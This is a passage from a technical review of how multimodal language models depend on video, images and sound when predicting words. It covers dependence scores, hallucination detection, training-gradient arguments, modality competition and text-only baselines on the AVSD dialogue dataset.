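The dependence scores from 2026 need only one model. Researchers run it twice on the same text, once with the recording or image and once without, and measure how much the prediction changes. Most of this work uses still images, and much of it aims to improve training.

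Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary. With P for the prediction with the image and P₀ for the prediction without it, the score at one position is

$$S_t = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{P_0(v)}$$

where v runs over the vocabulary. The score is zero if the two predictions are identical, and it is never negative. To see how it works, suppose that only three words could end the towel answer, with these probabilities:

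| Last word | Without the video | With the video |
|---|---|---|
| bed | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| chair | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| floor | 0.25 | 0.20 |

"Chair" contributes 0.6 × log(0.60/0.05), or 1.49. "Bed" contributes −0.25 and "floor" −0.04, so the score is 1.20. This score is for the position, so it is the same whichever word the program picks. If the program picked "bed" at random from the right-hand column, "bed" would also get 1.20, even though the video had made it less likely.

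Ye and colleagues considered using the change in entropy instead, but rejected it. If a model predicts "bed" with a probability of 0.9 from the text alone, and "chair" with a probability of 0.9 once the image is added, the entropy is the same. The KL divergence is 1.76, so it reflects the correction.

They describe the score as the information that the image contributes to the next token. This is exact only if the model's prediction without the image equals the average of its predictions over all the images that could have gone with the text. A model may not produce that average when the image is removed, particularly if it has rarely had to answer such questions without an image. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) more cautiously call their own score a diagnostic heuristic in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*

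Their score is simpler. It is the difference between the log-probabilities of one token, with its sign kept:

$$\Delta_t = \log P(y_t) - \log P_0(y_t)$$

A positive value means that the image made the token more likely, and a negative value that it made it less likely. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Visual Dependence-Aware Framework for Multimodal Unsupervised Continual Post-Training*, divide the same difference by the sum of the two losses, which keeps the result between −1 and 1:

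$$D_t = \frac{\ell_0 - \ell}{\ell_0 + \ell}$$

Here ℓ is the token's loss with the image and ℓ₀ is its loss with an image that contains no information. Because of the division, D can be high even for words that were easy to predict without the image. If the image raises a word's probability from 0.99 to 0.999, D is 0.82. If it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.60, which matters far more to the answer, D is only 0.71.

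The studies also remove the image in different ways. Zhao and colleagues replace the visual features with zeros. Ye and colleagues keep the image tokens but block the model's access to them, because deleting them would change the positions of all the words that follow. These choices can affect the result. InstructBLIP, one of the three models that Zhao and colleagues tested, had scores close to zero throughout. They attribute this to its design, in which a set of learned vectors sits between the image and the language model and dominates what the language model receives, rather than concluding that the model never uses images.

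### Four cases

The four cases below use invented probabilities for words in the reference answer about the towels.

| Case | With the video | Without it | Loss with the video | Absolute difference | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "chair": the video helps | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 2.48 | +2.48 |
| "the": the video hardly matters | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | +0.02 |
| "chair": the video makes the prediction worse | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.30 | 1.39 | −1.39 |
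| "chair": the video changes nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the score behaves as a dependence score should. The third row could arise if the text made "chair" a reasonable guess but the model mistook the chair in the video for a bed. An absolute difference, such as W_CF, gives this word a high score, so a reader could easily mistake it for a well-grounded one. The sign of the difference shows that the video made the prediction worse. Li and colleagues take any value of zero or below to mean that a token depends mainly on the language context. That fits the fourth row but not the third, where the video had a large effect in the wrong direction.

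KL divergence has no sign either, and the usual shortcut for estimating it can make the third row look even better than the first. A full sum over more than 100,000 tokens takes a lot of memory, so Ye and colleagues estimate it from the one token that the model wrote. With r for that token's probability without the image divided by its probability with it, the estimate is

$$(r - 1) - \log r$$

This estimate equals the KL divergence when averaged over many sampled tokens, but it can be far off for a single token. If the model had written "chair", the estimate would be 1.57 in the first case and 1.61 in the third.

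The fourth row shows the most serious problem. It has the highest loss of the four and a dependence score of zero. The correct word was in the video and the user needed it, but the model didn't use the video to predict it. Dependence scores measure how much a model used the recording, not how much it needed to, so a model that ignored every recording would score zero on every word, including those it got wrong for that reason.

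"Just" could also have a probability of 0.05 both with and without the video, and nothing would be wrong. The probabilities can't distinguish a word that no recording would help predict from one that the model should have taken from the recording. Telling them apart requires a judgement from outside the model about which words need the recording. Liu and colleagues made this judgement by hand for a few answers. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5 the image, the question and the model's response, and asked it to list the words that couldn't be worked out without the image. Another model could also provide evidence. If its probability for "chair" rose from 0.05 without the clip to 0.60 with it, the clip must have contained information that helped predict the word.

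For words that need the recording, KL divergence can help distinguish an ignored video from a misperceived one. Suppose the correct word is "chair", and the video leaves its probability at 0.05 but moves "bed" from 0.70 to 0.20 and "floor" from 0.25 to 0.75. The difference for "chair" is still zero, but the KL divergence is 0.57, so the model used the video but misperceived it. If the KL divergence were also zero, the video would have had no effect on the prediction. KL divergence must be summed over the whole vocabulary, because an estimate from "chair" alone would be zero in both cases.

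### Do hallucinated words have lower scores?

If models hallucinate because they follow the text and ignore the image, hallucinated words should look like the fourth case. Ye and colleagues tested this by having Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, describe 5,000 photographs in detail. They checked each object in the captions against a list of the objects in the photograph. Objects that were in the photograph had a higher average dependence score than objects the model made up.

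We would expect this if many of the invented objects come from the language prior. A caption model that has written about a kitchen can add a fridge without using the picture. But the comparison is between averages, so some hallucinated words can still have high scores, for example if the model mistook a cupboard for a fridge.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much the scores of supported and hallucinated words overlap. On 100 photographs, the average score was 0.211 for supported words and 0.185 for hallucinated ones, a small difference. They also calculated the AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated word scores lower than a randomly chosen supported word. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was 0.574 on these photographs and 0.588 on a set of 50, so the score is a poor detector of individual errors.

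On the 50 photographs, entropy had an AUROC of 0.380 and the model's confidence in its top choice had one of 0.401. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for their score, since both fall below chance. But reversing the two measures would raise their AUROCs to 0.620 and 0.599, both slightly better than the dependence score. With so few photographs, these differences are too small to rank the three measures.

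In the same data, a low dependence score is a poor predictor of hallucination. Of the tokens in the lowest-scoring tenth, 1.60 per cent were labelled as hallucinated, against 0.43 per cent in the second-highest tenth. The trend is as expected, but more than 98 per cent of the lowest-scoring tokens had no hallucination label. Many words in a caption don't depend on the image, so they normally score low.

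Li and colleagues describe a case in which a model's dependence on the image and its accuracy fell together. They trained the model on a series of new tasks and then returned to an old one. Its dependence on the image had been concentrated on words such as "photo" and "phone", but after the training it spread to words such as "object" and "and". The model also replaced a correct answer with a hallucinated one. Both changes happened during the same training, but this doesn't establish that one caused the other.

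A high score doesn't guarantee that a word is reliable either. Among tokens that depend strongly on the image, *PRPO* (2026) compares those whose dependence stays stable when the image changes slightly with those whose dependence does not, which it calls "brittle anchors". Both groups contain the same kinds of words. A digit or the word "angle" may depend strongly on the image and still change after a disturbance too small to matter to a person. In a video dialogue, a model might use the video to count three knocks, then report two when the clip is slightly more compressed.

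### Scores for video and sound

Wang and colleagues had a model with 7 billion parameters answer questions about video clips. They scored each token in its answers by the absolute difference between the token's log-probability with the video and with the video blanked out. Words with high scores included "person", "door" and "blue", which are the sort of words that users of AVSD ask about.

They then kept all the frames but shuffled their order, and "first", "then" and "appear" had high scores. A shuffled clip still shows the door and its colour, so the second test separates words that depend on the order of events from words that depend on what is in view. The work on still images has no equivalent distinction. If a model answers "he sits down and then opens the laptop", and "laptop" has a high score in the first test but "then" scores zero in the second, the model probably took the order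 from patterns in its training data rather than from the clip.

There is less work on sound. *Reward-Tilted On-Policy Distillation for Acoustic Grounding in Audio-Language Models* (2026) compares the probability that a teacher model gives to each possible next token with and without the audio. It then steers the smaller model that learns from the teacher towards the tokens whose probability the audio raises most. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is the same signed difference that Zhao and colleagues use for images. Here it is calculated for every candidate token, so a word such as "siren" can get a high value even if the smaller model wrote something else, which is not possible when only the words a model wrote are scored.

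Removing the picture or sound from a clip that has both can give a misleading result, because the model may rely on the other instead. Suppose a model gives "barks" a probability of 0.80 for a clip of a barking dog. Without the sound, it might still give 0.75 because the dog's mouth is opening and closing. The difference in log probability is only 0.06, even if the model relied on the bark when the sound was present. In *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) warn that the effect of removing an input depends on the evidence it supplied, how the model compensates for its loss, and what replaces it.

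Cascone and colleagues therefore divided up each word's score without removing anything. They used the logit, the raw score a model gives each possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities. They traced it back through the model and calculated how much of it came from the positions that hold video, audio, the prompt and the words already written. They did this for one-sentence captions that nine models wrote about 300 videos.

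In one clip, a man is on screen and a baby cries out of view. The video contributed more than the audio to the word "man", while the audio contributed more to "baby". Across the whole set, video usually contributed more. In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, audio contributed more than video to 22 per cent of the words that name a sound, such as "crying", and to 8 per cent of the words that name its source, such as "baby". In Audio-Visual Flamingo, the figures were 37 and 16 per cent, and in the larger of two video-SALMONN models, both were zero.

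These figures cover only words that match a real sound in the clip, so they don't show how models produce wrong sound words. The position of a contribution also doesn't show where the information came from. The words already written may carry information from an earlier sound, and in models that mix video and audio tokens in one sequence, a video token may hold information about the sound next to it. Still, the figures suggest that for many sounds, models rely more on the picture than on the sound track.

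### Most of the dependence is in a few tokens

Several studies have found that a small share of tokens accounts for most of the total dependence. Ye and colleagues scored the tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's solutions to mathematical problems, chosen because they could not be solved without their diagrams. The number of tokens dropped steeply as the score rose, and only a few had very high scores. Numbers, nouns, verbs and adjectives had higher average scores than other words, as did the words that GPT-5 had listed as impossible to work out without the image.

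Cho, Park and Park (2026), in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, measured this concentration in a model's reasoning on geometry problems. They ranked the tokens in each response by dependence score. The top 3 per cent of each response, rounded up, made up 3.2 per cent of all tokens (33,180 of 1,050,423) and held 74.1 per cent of the total score. On average, a token in this group scored about 88 times as high as a token outside it. The researchers chose the cut-off, but the result doesn't depend much on it. With 2 per cent, the share would have been 9.2 percentage points lower, and with 4 per cent, 6.0 points higher.

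The true concentration may be a little weaker, because Cho and colleagues also estimated the KL divergence from single tokens instead of computing the full sum. These estimates add random variation, which tends to make scores look more unequal than they are.

They also checked that the predictions at the selected tokens depend on what the image shows, not just on whether there is an image. They replaced the image with a written list of facts from it, such as the length marked on one side of a triangle. Then they changed the facts, for example by adding 1 to a number. The predictions shifted more at the selected tokens than at the others.

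Zhao and colleagues counted the tokens whose score passed a threshold. They found 1,727 of 31,814 (5.43 per cent) in responses to HallusionBench, a test with misleading images, and 42 of 3,715 (1.13 per cent) in responses to MMHal-Bench, which asks open questions about photographs. The MMHal-Bench count is less than one token for every two responses, which seems too low for answers about what a photograph shows. Either the threshold missed many visual words, or the model wrote much of its text without using the image. A dependence score can't be used to tell which explanation is right, for the same reason that it can't separate "chair" from "just" in the fourth case.

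The scores also fell as the responses went on. Zhao and colleagues compared the first and second halves of responses to 30 photographs. The average score dropped from 0.39 to 0.07 in LLaVA-1.5 and from 1.13 to 0.41 in Shikra, two older models with 7 billion parameters each. They conclude that visual grounding weakens as the language prior builds up. Part of the drop may be harmless, because once a response has mentioned a red bus, the model can repeat the words correctly without the image, as it can with "towel" once that word is in the dialogue history.

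For audio, *CORD* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a different comparison. It measures the KL divergence between a model's predictions for a spoken question and for the same question as text. Four-fifths of the tokens had a divergence of 0.23 or less, and a few had much higher values, mostly early in the response. Since the model has the content of the question both times, this comparison shows where speech and text lead to different predictions, but not how much an answer depends on hearing something.

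None of these percentages applies directly to AVSD. All except *CORD*'s come from still images, and all come from text that models generated, often long chains of reasoning. AVSD answers are much shorter, so "leaves" and "chair" are two of the ten words in the towel answer, a far larger share than 3 per cent. Generated text also leaves out the words that a model failed to produce. If the model writes "bed" instead of "chair", only "bed" gets a score. The reference answers that Liu and colleagues used do include the missing word.

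Feng and colleagues provide evidence that words that depend on the image are also harder to predict. Two small models used the internal states of a larger one, Qwen3.5-4B, to propose several words at a time, and the larger model accepted words that matched its own choices. The researchers sorted the proposed words into four equal groups by the KL divergence between the larger model's predictions with and without the image. The larger model accepted 46 per cent of the words in the group that depended least on the image and 22 per cent in the group that depended most. The most dependent group also contained 44 per cent of the points where a proposal first went wrong, compared with 7 per cent for the least dependent. The gap appeared both for the small model trained on text alone and for the one trained on roughly 900,000 examples with images.

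## Why the usual training objective seldom corrects these words

Training penalises a model for every word of the reference answer that it predicts badly, so it ought to correct a missing "chair" or "blue" eventually. Liu and colleagues suggest it might not, because anchor tokens are closely tied to specific samples and so have "limited opportunity to be optimized". They don't measure this, and the most direct reading of their claim conflicts with the mathematics of the cross-entropy loss.

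### Badly predicted words get the largest corrections

Training follows the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each number in the model. The calculation starts at the logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026), which concerns text-only models, uses the standard result that the gradient on the logits is prediction minus target. With z for the logit of token v and y for the correct token, it is

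$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = P(v) - \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training gives the correct token's logit an upward correction of 1 − P(y), where P(y) is the probability the model assigns to that token. It gives every other token's logit a downward correction equal to that token's own probability.

Suppose that the reference answer is "he is wearing a blue shirt and jeans", that each word is one token, and that a model gives "blue" 0.05 and the other seven words 0.9 each. The loss on "blue" is 3.00, and the other seven lose 0.74 between them. One word in eight therefore carries 80 per cent of the loss, although the perplexity of the sentence is only about 1.6. "Blue" gets a correction of 0.95, and each of the other words gets 0.10. (Its share of the total correction is 58 per cent, less than its share of the loss, because a correction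 can't exceed 1 however wrong the prediction is.)

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, proved a similar result for the layers inside a model. They assume that each layer stretches or shrinks small changes only within fixed limits. Under that assumption, the size of the gradient from one token at every layer lies between two bounds proportional to 1 − P(y).

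Researchers also measured the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a text model with 7 billion parameters, during reinforcement learning on logic puzzles. The gradients were roughly proportional to 1 − P(y), as predicted. In one test, they updated the model using only tokens with a probability below 0.25. This changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than training directly on those high-probability tokens did. Reinforcement learning often spreads one reward evenly over a whole answer, which is a separate difficulty. The comparison with ordinary training is still fair because the objective here was a weighted cross-entropy.

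The usual loss gives every token the same weight, but the gradients of two tokens differ whenever the model predicts one better than the other. Feng and colleagues overlook this in recent work on images when they write that a number taken from a chart gets "the same gradient" as a word that merely completes a phrase. A model also has an incentive to use the image wherever doing so would lower its loss. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, therefore go too far when they hypothesize that equal treatment of all tokens gives a model no incentive to separate visual words from text patterns.

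Too little correction is therefore a poor explanation for the errors. A better one has to account for how training can keep making large corrections on a word without the model learning to predict it from the recording.

### Two clips with the same text

Two clips can have the same question, dialogue history and first words of the answer, "he is wearing a", while the next word is "blue" for one and "red" for the other. For simplicity, we assume that each logit is the sum of a part computed from the text and a part computed from the video. The text part is then identical for both clips.

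Early in training, the model might give each colour a probability of 0.05, for a loss of 3.00 on the word. Without using the video, the text part can learn that a colour comes next and that blue and red are equally common. This raises the probability of each colour to 0.5 and lowers the loss to ln 2, or 0.69, a reduction of 77 per cent.

| | Correction to "blue" | Correction to "red" |
|---|---|---|
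| Clip with the blue shirt | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Clip with the red shirt | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total for the text part | 0 | 0 |

Both clips still produce large corrections, but these cancel in the text part. If the text part's probabilities shifted to 0.6 for "blue" and 0.4 for "red", the average loss would rise to 0.71, and training would reverse the shift.

Only the video part can improve the prediction now. Let x₁ and x₂ be the features of the two clips, meaning the lists of numbers that describe them, and let w be the weights that connect these features to the logit of "blue". The gradient of the total loss is

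$$\frac{\partial (\ell_1 + \ell_2)}{\partial w} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)$$

If the features are identical, this is zero, and the loss stays at ln 2 no matter how long training runs. If they differ, the weights begin to separate the clips. With fixed features and a step of size η, one step increases the difference between the two clips in the gap between the colours' logits by η|x₁ − x₂|². A feature difference a tenth as large therefore gives a hundredth of the progress per step. An encoder that is also learning can enlarge the difference, but it first has to locate the shirt.

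Answers are rarely so evenly balanced. If nine in ten clips with the same text show two people and the tenth shows three, the text part settles at a probability of 0.9 for "two", where nine upward corrections of 0.1 cancel one downward correction of 0.9. A program that picks the most probable word will answer "two" every time, and the average loss has already fallen to 0.33.

Li and colleagues, who study visual dependence in still images, warn that a model can pick up text patterns. After training on multiple-choice tasks, for example, it may reply with option labels to open questions that it used to answer normally.

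### What the recording can still add

The result for the two clips is a special case of an identity in information theory. Write Y for the next word, X for all the text before it and R for the recording. The entropy H is the lowest average loss that any model could reach with the inputs named after the bar. *VIG* (2026) applies the identity to words about still images, and the same formula holds for a recording:

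$$H(Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X, R) + I(Y; R \mid X)$$

The last term is the mutual information between the word and the recording, given the text. A model that has learned everything it can from the text has a loss of H(Y | X), and the recording can reduce that loss by at most the mutual information. The remaining loss, H(Y | X, R), comes from uncertainty that the recording cannot resolve, such as whether the person answering will say "just".

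For the blue and red shirts, the uncertainty is ln 2 with the text alone and zero with the video, so the mutual information is ln 2. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when two visual conditions are equally likely, as they are here, the mutual information equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two predictions from their 50–50 mixture. Ye and colleagues give the general form, the expected KL divergence between the predictions with and without the image.

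This gain is easy to miss in the perplexity of a whole answer. If the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.5 and each of the seven other words 0.9, the perplexity is 1.20. If the video then made "blue" certain, the perplexity would fall to 1.10. A researcher who watched only that figure would think the model was nearly finished when it had not yet learned anything about the shirt.

Lee and Hwang measured how much images lower the loss on individual words in the training data of LLaVA-1.5, an image model with 7 billion parameters. They compared the loss with the real image and with a blurred one at an early stage, when only the adapter between the vision encoder and the language model had been trained. With the real image, the loss was lower by 6.08 on "black", 5.99 on "lying" and 5.10 on "standing", but only 0.03 on "the" and 0.01 on "of". A difference of 6.08 means that the word was more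 than 400 times as likely with the real image as with the blurred one. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such words are, but they show that an image can supply a lot of information about a word even at this stage.

Mutual information is an average and is never negative, but the effect on a single answer can be negative. Lee and Hwang paired the answer "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl" with three photographs. The matching photograph lowered the average loss per token by 0.92, a photograph of a cat of another colour lowered it by 0.41, and a photograph of a dog raised it by 0.52.

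The identity also assumes averages over all possible dialogues, but a training set contains only some of them. If the history for the blue shirt mentions a laptop and the history for the red shirt mentions a broom, a large model can learn to write "blue" after "laptop". Its training loss on those two examples then falls to zero without the video, so the video can't reduce it further. The model will fail on a new clip of a man with a laptop and a green shirt. The same fact appears in a step of Lee and Hwang's derivation, where the uncertainty in the training data is zero with or without the image because each example has a single reference answer.

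This gives a more plausible reading of Liu and colleagues' remark. A word tied to one sample gets a large correction, but the model can learn to predict it by memorising the accompanying text, much as it can predict other words by copying from the dialogue history. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in AVSD training.

Training can increase the use of visual input in some tasks. In *Multimodal QUD* (2026), a model learned to write the questions that a scientific figure raises for a reader. Before training, the loss on the reference questions was 60 per cent higher without the figure than with it. After training, it was 94 per cent higher. The percentage was much lower for a model trained on text alone. Because these percentages are relative, they could rise even if the absolute gain from the figure shrank. For example, if the loss fell from 1.60 to 0.97 without the figure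 and from 1.00 to 0.50 with it, the percentages would be the same, but the gain would shrink from 0.60 to 0.47. Even so, the result is evidence that the usual training can teach a model to use visual input.

Feng and colleagues found that image-dependent words stay harder to predict even after training with images, which suggests the opposite, though less directly. When a block of proposed words began with one of the most image-dependent words, the larger model accepted 14 per cent of the block, compared with 33 per cent when it began with one of the least dependent. However, the small model never received the image, so it may have struggled because it had to decode the larger model's internal states or because there were more possible words to choose from.

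### Four possible obstacles

Even if the recording adds information, several things could keep a model from learning to use it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

| Possible obstacle | Proved | Measured | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples of each word with each kind of scene | A rare word's corrections balance at its frequency in the text | No direct measurement for video dialogue | That this explains the errors on anchor tokens |
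| One input learned first, slowing the others | In small networks that start from random values | Unequal use of inputs in several classifiers | That it explains word errors in omni models |
| Wrong reference answers | Random errors reduce what the recording can add | No error rate for grounded words in AVSD | That errors are frequent enough to matter |
| Weak sound features | A model can't recover information the features have lost | Interference from noisy features, in other tasks | That this explains sound errors in AVSD |

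### Few examples of each word and scene

Suppose "harmonica" is the correct next word for one in 100 clips with the same text. Once the text part of the model gives the word a probability of 0.01, the one upward correction of 0.99 cancels the 99 downward corrections of 0.01. To do better, the model has to detect something the harmonica clips have in common. If there are five such clips and four were filmed on a sofa, the sofa may be easier to detect than the harmonica.

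More passes through the data don't solve this, since they repeat the same five clips. They correct the model's prediction of the word more often but provide no new evidence about which part of the picture matters. This supports Liu and colleagues' concern about specific samples, although "a shortage of different examples" describes the problem better than "limited opportunity". The DSTC7 training set has only about 77,000 answers, so uncommon objects and sounds may well appear in only a few clips.

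The closest evidence comes from image generation, where some models build a picture from a large fixed list of visual tokens. The gradient analysis in *SNCE* (2026) shows that the usual loss raises the probability of only the correct token and lowers the probability of tokens that would have looked almost the same. Rare tokens are seldom raised. A dialogue model has a similar problem if the reference answer is "blue" and it predicts "navy", because training lowers "navy" like any other wrong word. The analogy is reasonable, but *SNCE* doesn't measure dialogue models. Testing it on them would require counting how often each word occurs with each kind of scene and comparing the counts with errors on new clips.

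### One input learned first

A modality is a type of input, such as picture, sound or text. In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved that a network can reach zero training error on two modalities together while learning one of them poorly. Their network has a one-layer encoder for each modality, adds the encoders' outputs to assign each example to a class, and learns by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. In most training examples, either modality alone is enough to identify the class.

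The encoders start from random values, so for each class one of them happens to match the useful feature slightly better. Early in training, the strength of the match, Γ, grows roughly as

$$\Gamma_{\text{new}} \approx \Gamma + \eta A\,\Gamma^{\,q-1}, \qquad q \ge 3$$

where η is the step size, A is roughly constant and q comes from the shape of the network's activation function. A stronger match therefore grows disproportionately faster. With q = 4, the same A for both encoders and very small steps, matches of 0.10 and 0.08 develop very differently. When the first reaches 1, the second is only at 0.13. The network can now predict the class from the first modality, so the error shrinks and the second encoder gets little further correction. It stays near its starting level until training has almost finished.

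The theorem gives the poorly learned encoder a test error of at least 1/K when it works alone, where K is the number of classes. If the classes are equally common, a network that missed one class completely and got the rest right would have an error of 1/K. Huang and colleagues describe this as almost random guessing, but random guessing would have a much higher error of 1 − 1/K. Their experiment on classifying products from photographs and text fits the pattern of missed classes. The image encoder from the joint network had zero accuracy on some classes, such as "fabric", although a network trained on images alone had learned something about them.

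Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, measured a strong imbalance in networks that exchange information between modalities at several layers. One network recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth measurements. Its colour branch lost 63 per cent of its accuracy when the researchers cut it off from the depth information, while the depth branch lost 1 per cent when cut off from the colour information.

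The greedy learner hypothesis is a proposed explanation for the measured imbalance between modalities. It holds that a network relies on whichever modality it learns fastest and then stops learning from the others. In a test of the hypothesis, balancing the speeds at which networks learned from each modality improved accuracy on new examples on three datasets. This supports speed as a cause of the imbalance in these networks, all of which were classifiers.

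A model may not learn the most useful modality first. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) gives a toy example in which the modality learned first lowers the loss less than the one learned second. The order depends on the statistics of the data, so a model could learn common phrases before it learns to recognise a shirt, even if recognising the shirt would improve its answers more.

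Competition between text and video explains errors on grounded tokens less well than it seems to. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) derives this competition for a predictor that adds a text part to a visual part, where the corrections to both parts contain the same error term. If the text part brings that error close to zero, the correction to the visual encoder vanishes, even if the encoder is still poor. But in the blue and red shirt example, the text part can't bring the error below 0.5 for either clip. The visual part therefore keeps getting corrections until it separates the clips, unless the model memorises the answers from other details in the text.

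The argument is stronger when two inputs carry the same information. If most clips of barking dogs show the dog, a model can learn "barks" from the picture, and its error becomes small before it has learned much from the sound. It then has trouble when the dog is out of view. Competition between picture and sound may therefore explain some sound errors that competition with text can't. No one has proved this for a video dialogue model.

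Whether any of this applies to omni models depends partly on how training starts. Huang and colleagues' proof assumes that both encoders start from random values, and their analysis doesn't cover pre-trained encoders. Omni models typically start with separately pre-trained encoders and a pre-trained language model, so they don't meet this assumption. But this pre-training also means the model starts out much better at using text than at using the recording.

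A follow-up shows that the state of the encoders at the start of joint training can greatly affect the final accuracy. In *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the encoders separately before training them together. On CREMA-D, a dataset of actors speaking with different emotions, they gave the audio encoder five passes through the data. The final accuracy was 60.1 per cent when the visual encoder had one pass and 81.3 per cent when it had 100.

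Some of that gain may come from 99 extra passes of visual training. But Tang and colleagues also proved that a balanced start can reduce the error for a simplified data model like Huang and colleagues'. The error bound falls as 1/K² if the modalities don't compete, but only as 1/K if they do. The balance is hard to find because too much early training on the weaker modality can reverse the imbalance.

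*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports that disturbances early in training had lasting effects on how networks combined two sources, even when the sources were similar images, such as stereo views, and neither was more informative than the other. From this, the paper argues that training on text first and adding vision and sound later may leave a model unable to represent information that exists only in the combination. This is still a conjecture about language models, since the experiments used paired images rather than dialogue.

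Researchers still design training to limit competition between modalities. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) cites theoretical work on a temporary phase in which a network uses only one modality. That phase can leave a lasting bias, which adjusting the gradients alone doesn't fully remove. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) trains one encoder on images, video, audio and video with sound. It adds up the gradients from all four before each update so that no single source determines the update. A source with larger gradients can still influence the total more. This schedule is evidence that competition remains a practical concern, but not that it causes wrong words.

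### Wrong reference answers

Large corrections help only if the reference is right. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that a reference word may get a low probability because it contains something the model needs to learn, or because the model has a sensible alternative and the reference may be noisy. The usual loss makes an equally large correction in both cases. Their argument and experiments concern text-only models, but in video training, a colour that an annotator got wrong would get the same large correction as a colour the model failed to see.

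Suppose that one in ten references in the two-shirt example gives the wrong colour, with errors equally common in both directions. A model that sees every shirt perfectly then minimises its average loss by giving the colour it sees a probability of 0.9, which leaves a loss of 0.33. A model that uses only the text still has a loss of 0.69. The errors therefore reduce the gain from the video by nearly half, from 0.69 to 0.37.

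Different words for the same thing have a milder effect. If half the references for a blue shirt say "navy", and no red shirt gets that word, the loss is higher but the model can still use the video to tell the shirts apart just as well. Noise that depends on the text may be worse. Lee and Hwang note that text-only language models wrote much of the data for training image models, and that some of it is irrelevant to the picture or misleading. If such a model writes "bed" because the dialogue mentions a bedroom, training on that answer teaches the language prior directly.

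The people who wrote the AVSD answers could watch the video, so this kind of noise should be less common there. But they had also read the clip's script, so an answer may include a detail from the script that the video doesn't show. Without a count of such cases, we can only guess how much label noise matters in AVSD.

A remedy for noise can make grounded words harder to learn. One method that Li, He and colleagues discuss reduces the weight of tokens to which the model gives a low probability. If the weight equals the probability, the correction to "blue" in the eight-word answer falls from 0.95 to 0.048. That is about half the 0.09 for each easy word, such as "he", even though "blue" needed the most correction.

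### Weak sound features

A model can learn only from what its features preserve. Processing a recording can't add information about the correct word, so the features never have more mutual information with that word than the recording does. If recordings of two knocks and three knocks produce the same features, no amount of training on those features will teach the model to tell them apart.

Early AVSD systems often used coarse sound features, such as the 128 numbers that Yoon and colleagues suspected held too little information. Liu and colleagues used four-second features. Small differences between features would also slow learning because of the squared term in the two-clip calculation. Neither study settles how much of the error comes from coarse features and how much from a model that doesn't use the sound it gets.

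Noise in the features could make the problem worse. In *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025) analysed networks in which the same internal units carry features from several modalities. A unit might combine useful information from the picture with useful information and noise from the sound. The network can't reduce the noise through that unit without also losing some information from the picture, so it may learn to ignore the sound. They proved results of this kind under simplifying assumptions and supported them with experiments on hospital records and on digits presented as images and sound.

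One of their results gives a lower bound on the share of units that mix modalities. If all the encoders produce equally long lists of numbers, the bound is one half for two modalities and two-thirds for three. It is only about 0.6 per cent for Yoon and colleagues' features, in which sound had a very small share. The true share of such units could be much higher, but the theorem is little reason to blame this kind of interference for that system's sound errors.

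Coarse features are also less likely to explain current models' errors. Qwen3-Omni's audio encoder produces 50 vectors for every four seconds of audio, and He and colleagues considerably improved that model's answers without changing its encoders.

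## Tests that take the video or sound away

When a question can be answered from the text alone, training on it rewards a model for relying on text patterns, and testing on it can make a model that ignores the recording look better than it is. Researchers measure how common these questions are by removing the video or sound and counting the answers that are still right.

One test is to train a separate model that never receives the recording. Its score measures how well a model can do on that dataset from the text alone. Researchers can also give an already trained model silence instead of the sound, which tests how that particular model behaves without it. The AVSD studies mostly trained separate models, while recent work on audio uses silence.

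### How far text goes on AVSD

A model that received only the question beat the first published AVSD system, which used the video, the sound and the dialogue. That system, from *End-to-End Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog using Multimodal Attention-Based Video Features* (2018), had a CIDEr score of 0.766 on the 733 test dialogues then available. *A Simple Baseline for Audio-Visual Scene-Aware Dialog* describes a network about half the size of that system, trained on the questions and answers alone, that scored 0.815. Adding the other inputs raised the score only slowly.

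| Input | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Question | 0.815 |
| Question and history | 0.843 |
| Question, history and four video frames | 0.869 |
| Question, history, four frames and sound | 0.874 |
| All of these, with attention to select the relevant parts | 0.941 |

The comparison with the 2018 system isn't entirely fair, because the question-only network had internal vectors twice as long. The comparison within the table is fairer, and there the question alone is enough to reach 87 per cent of the best score.

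The paper suggests several reasons. A common question is how many people are in the video, and in many clips there is only one. Asking whether a scene is indoors is nearly pointless, since most of the clips show indoor activities. Some questions contain their own answer, such as "this person is standing in a kitchen correct?" The scores also reward a well-formed sentence more than a correct one.

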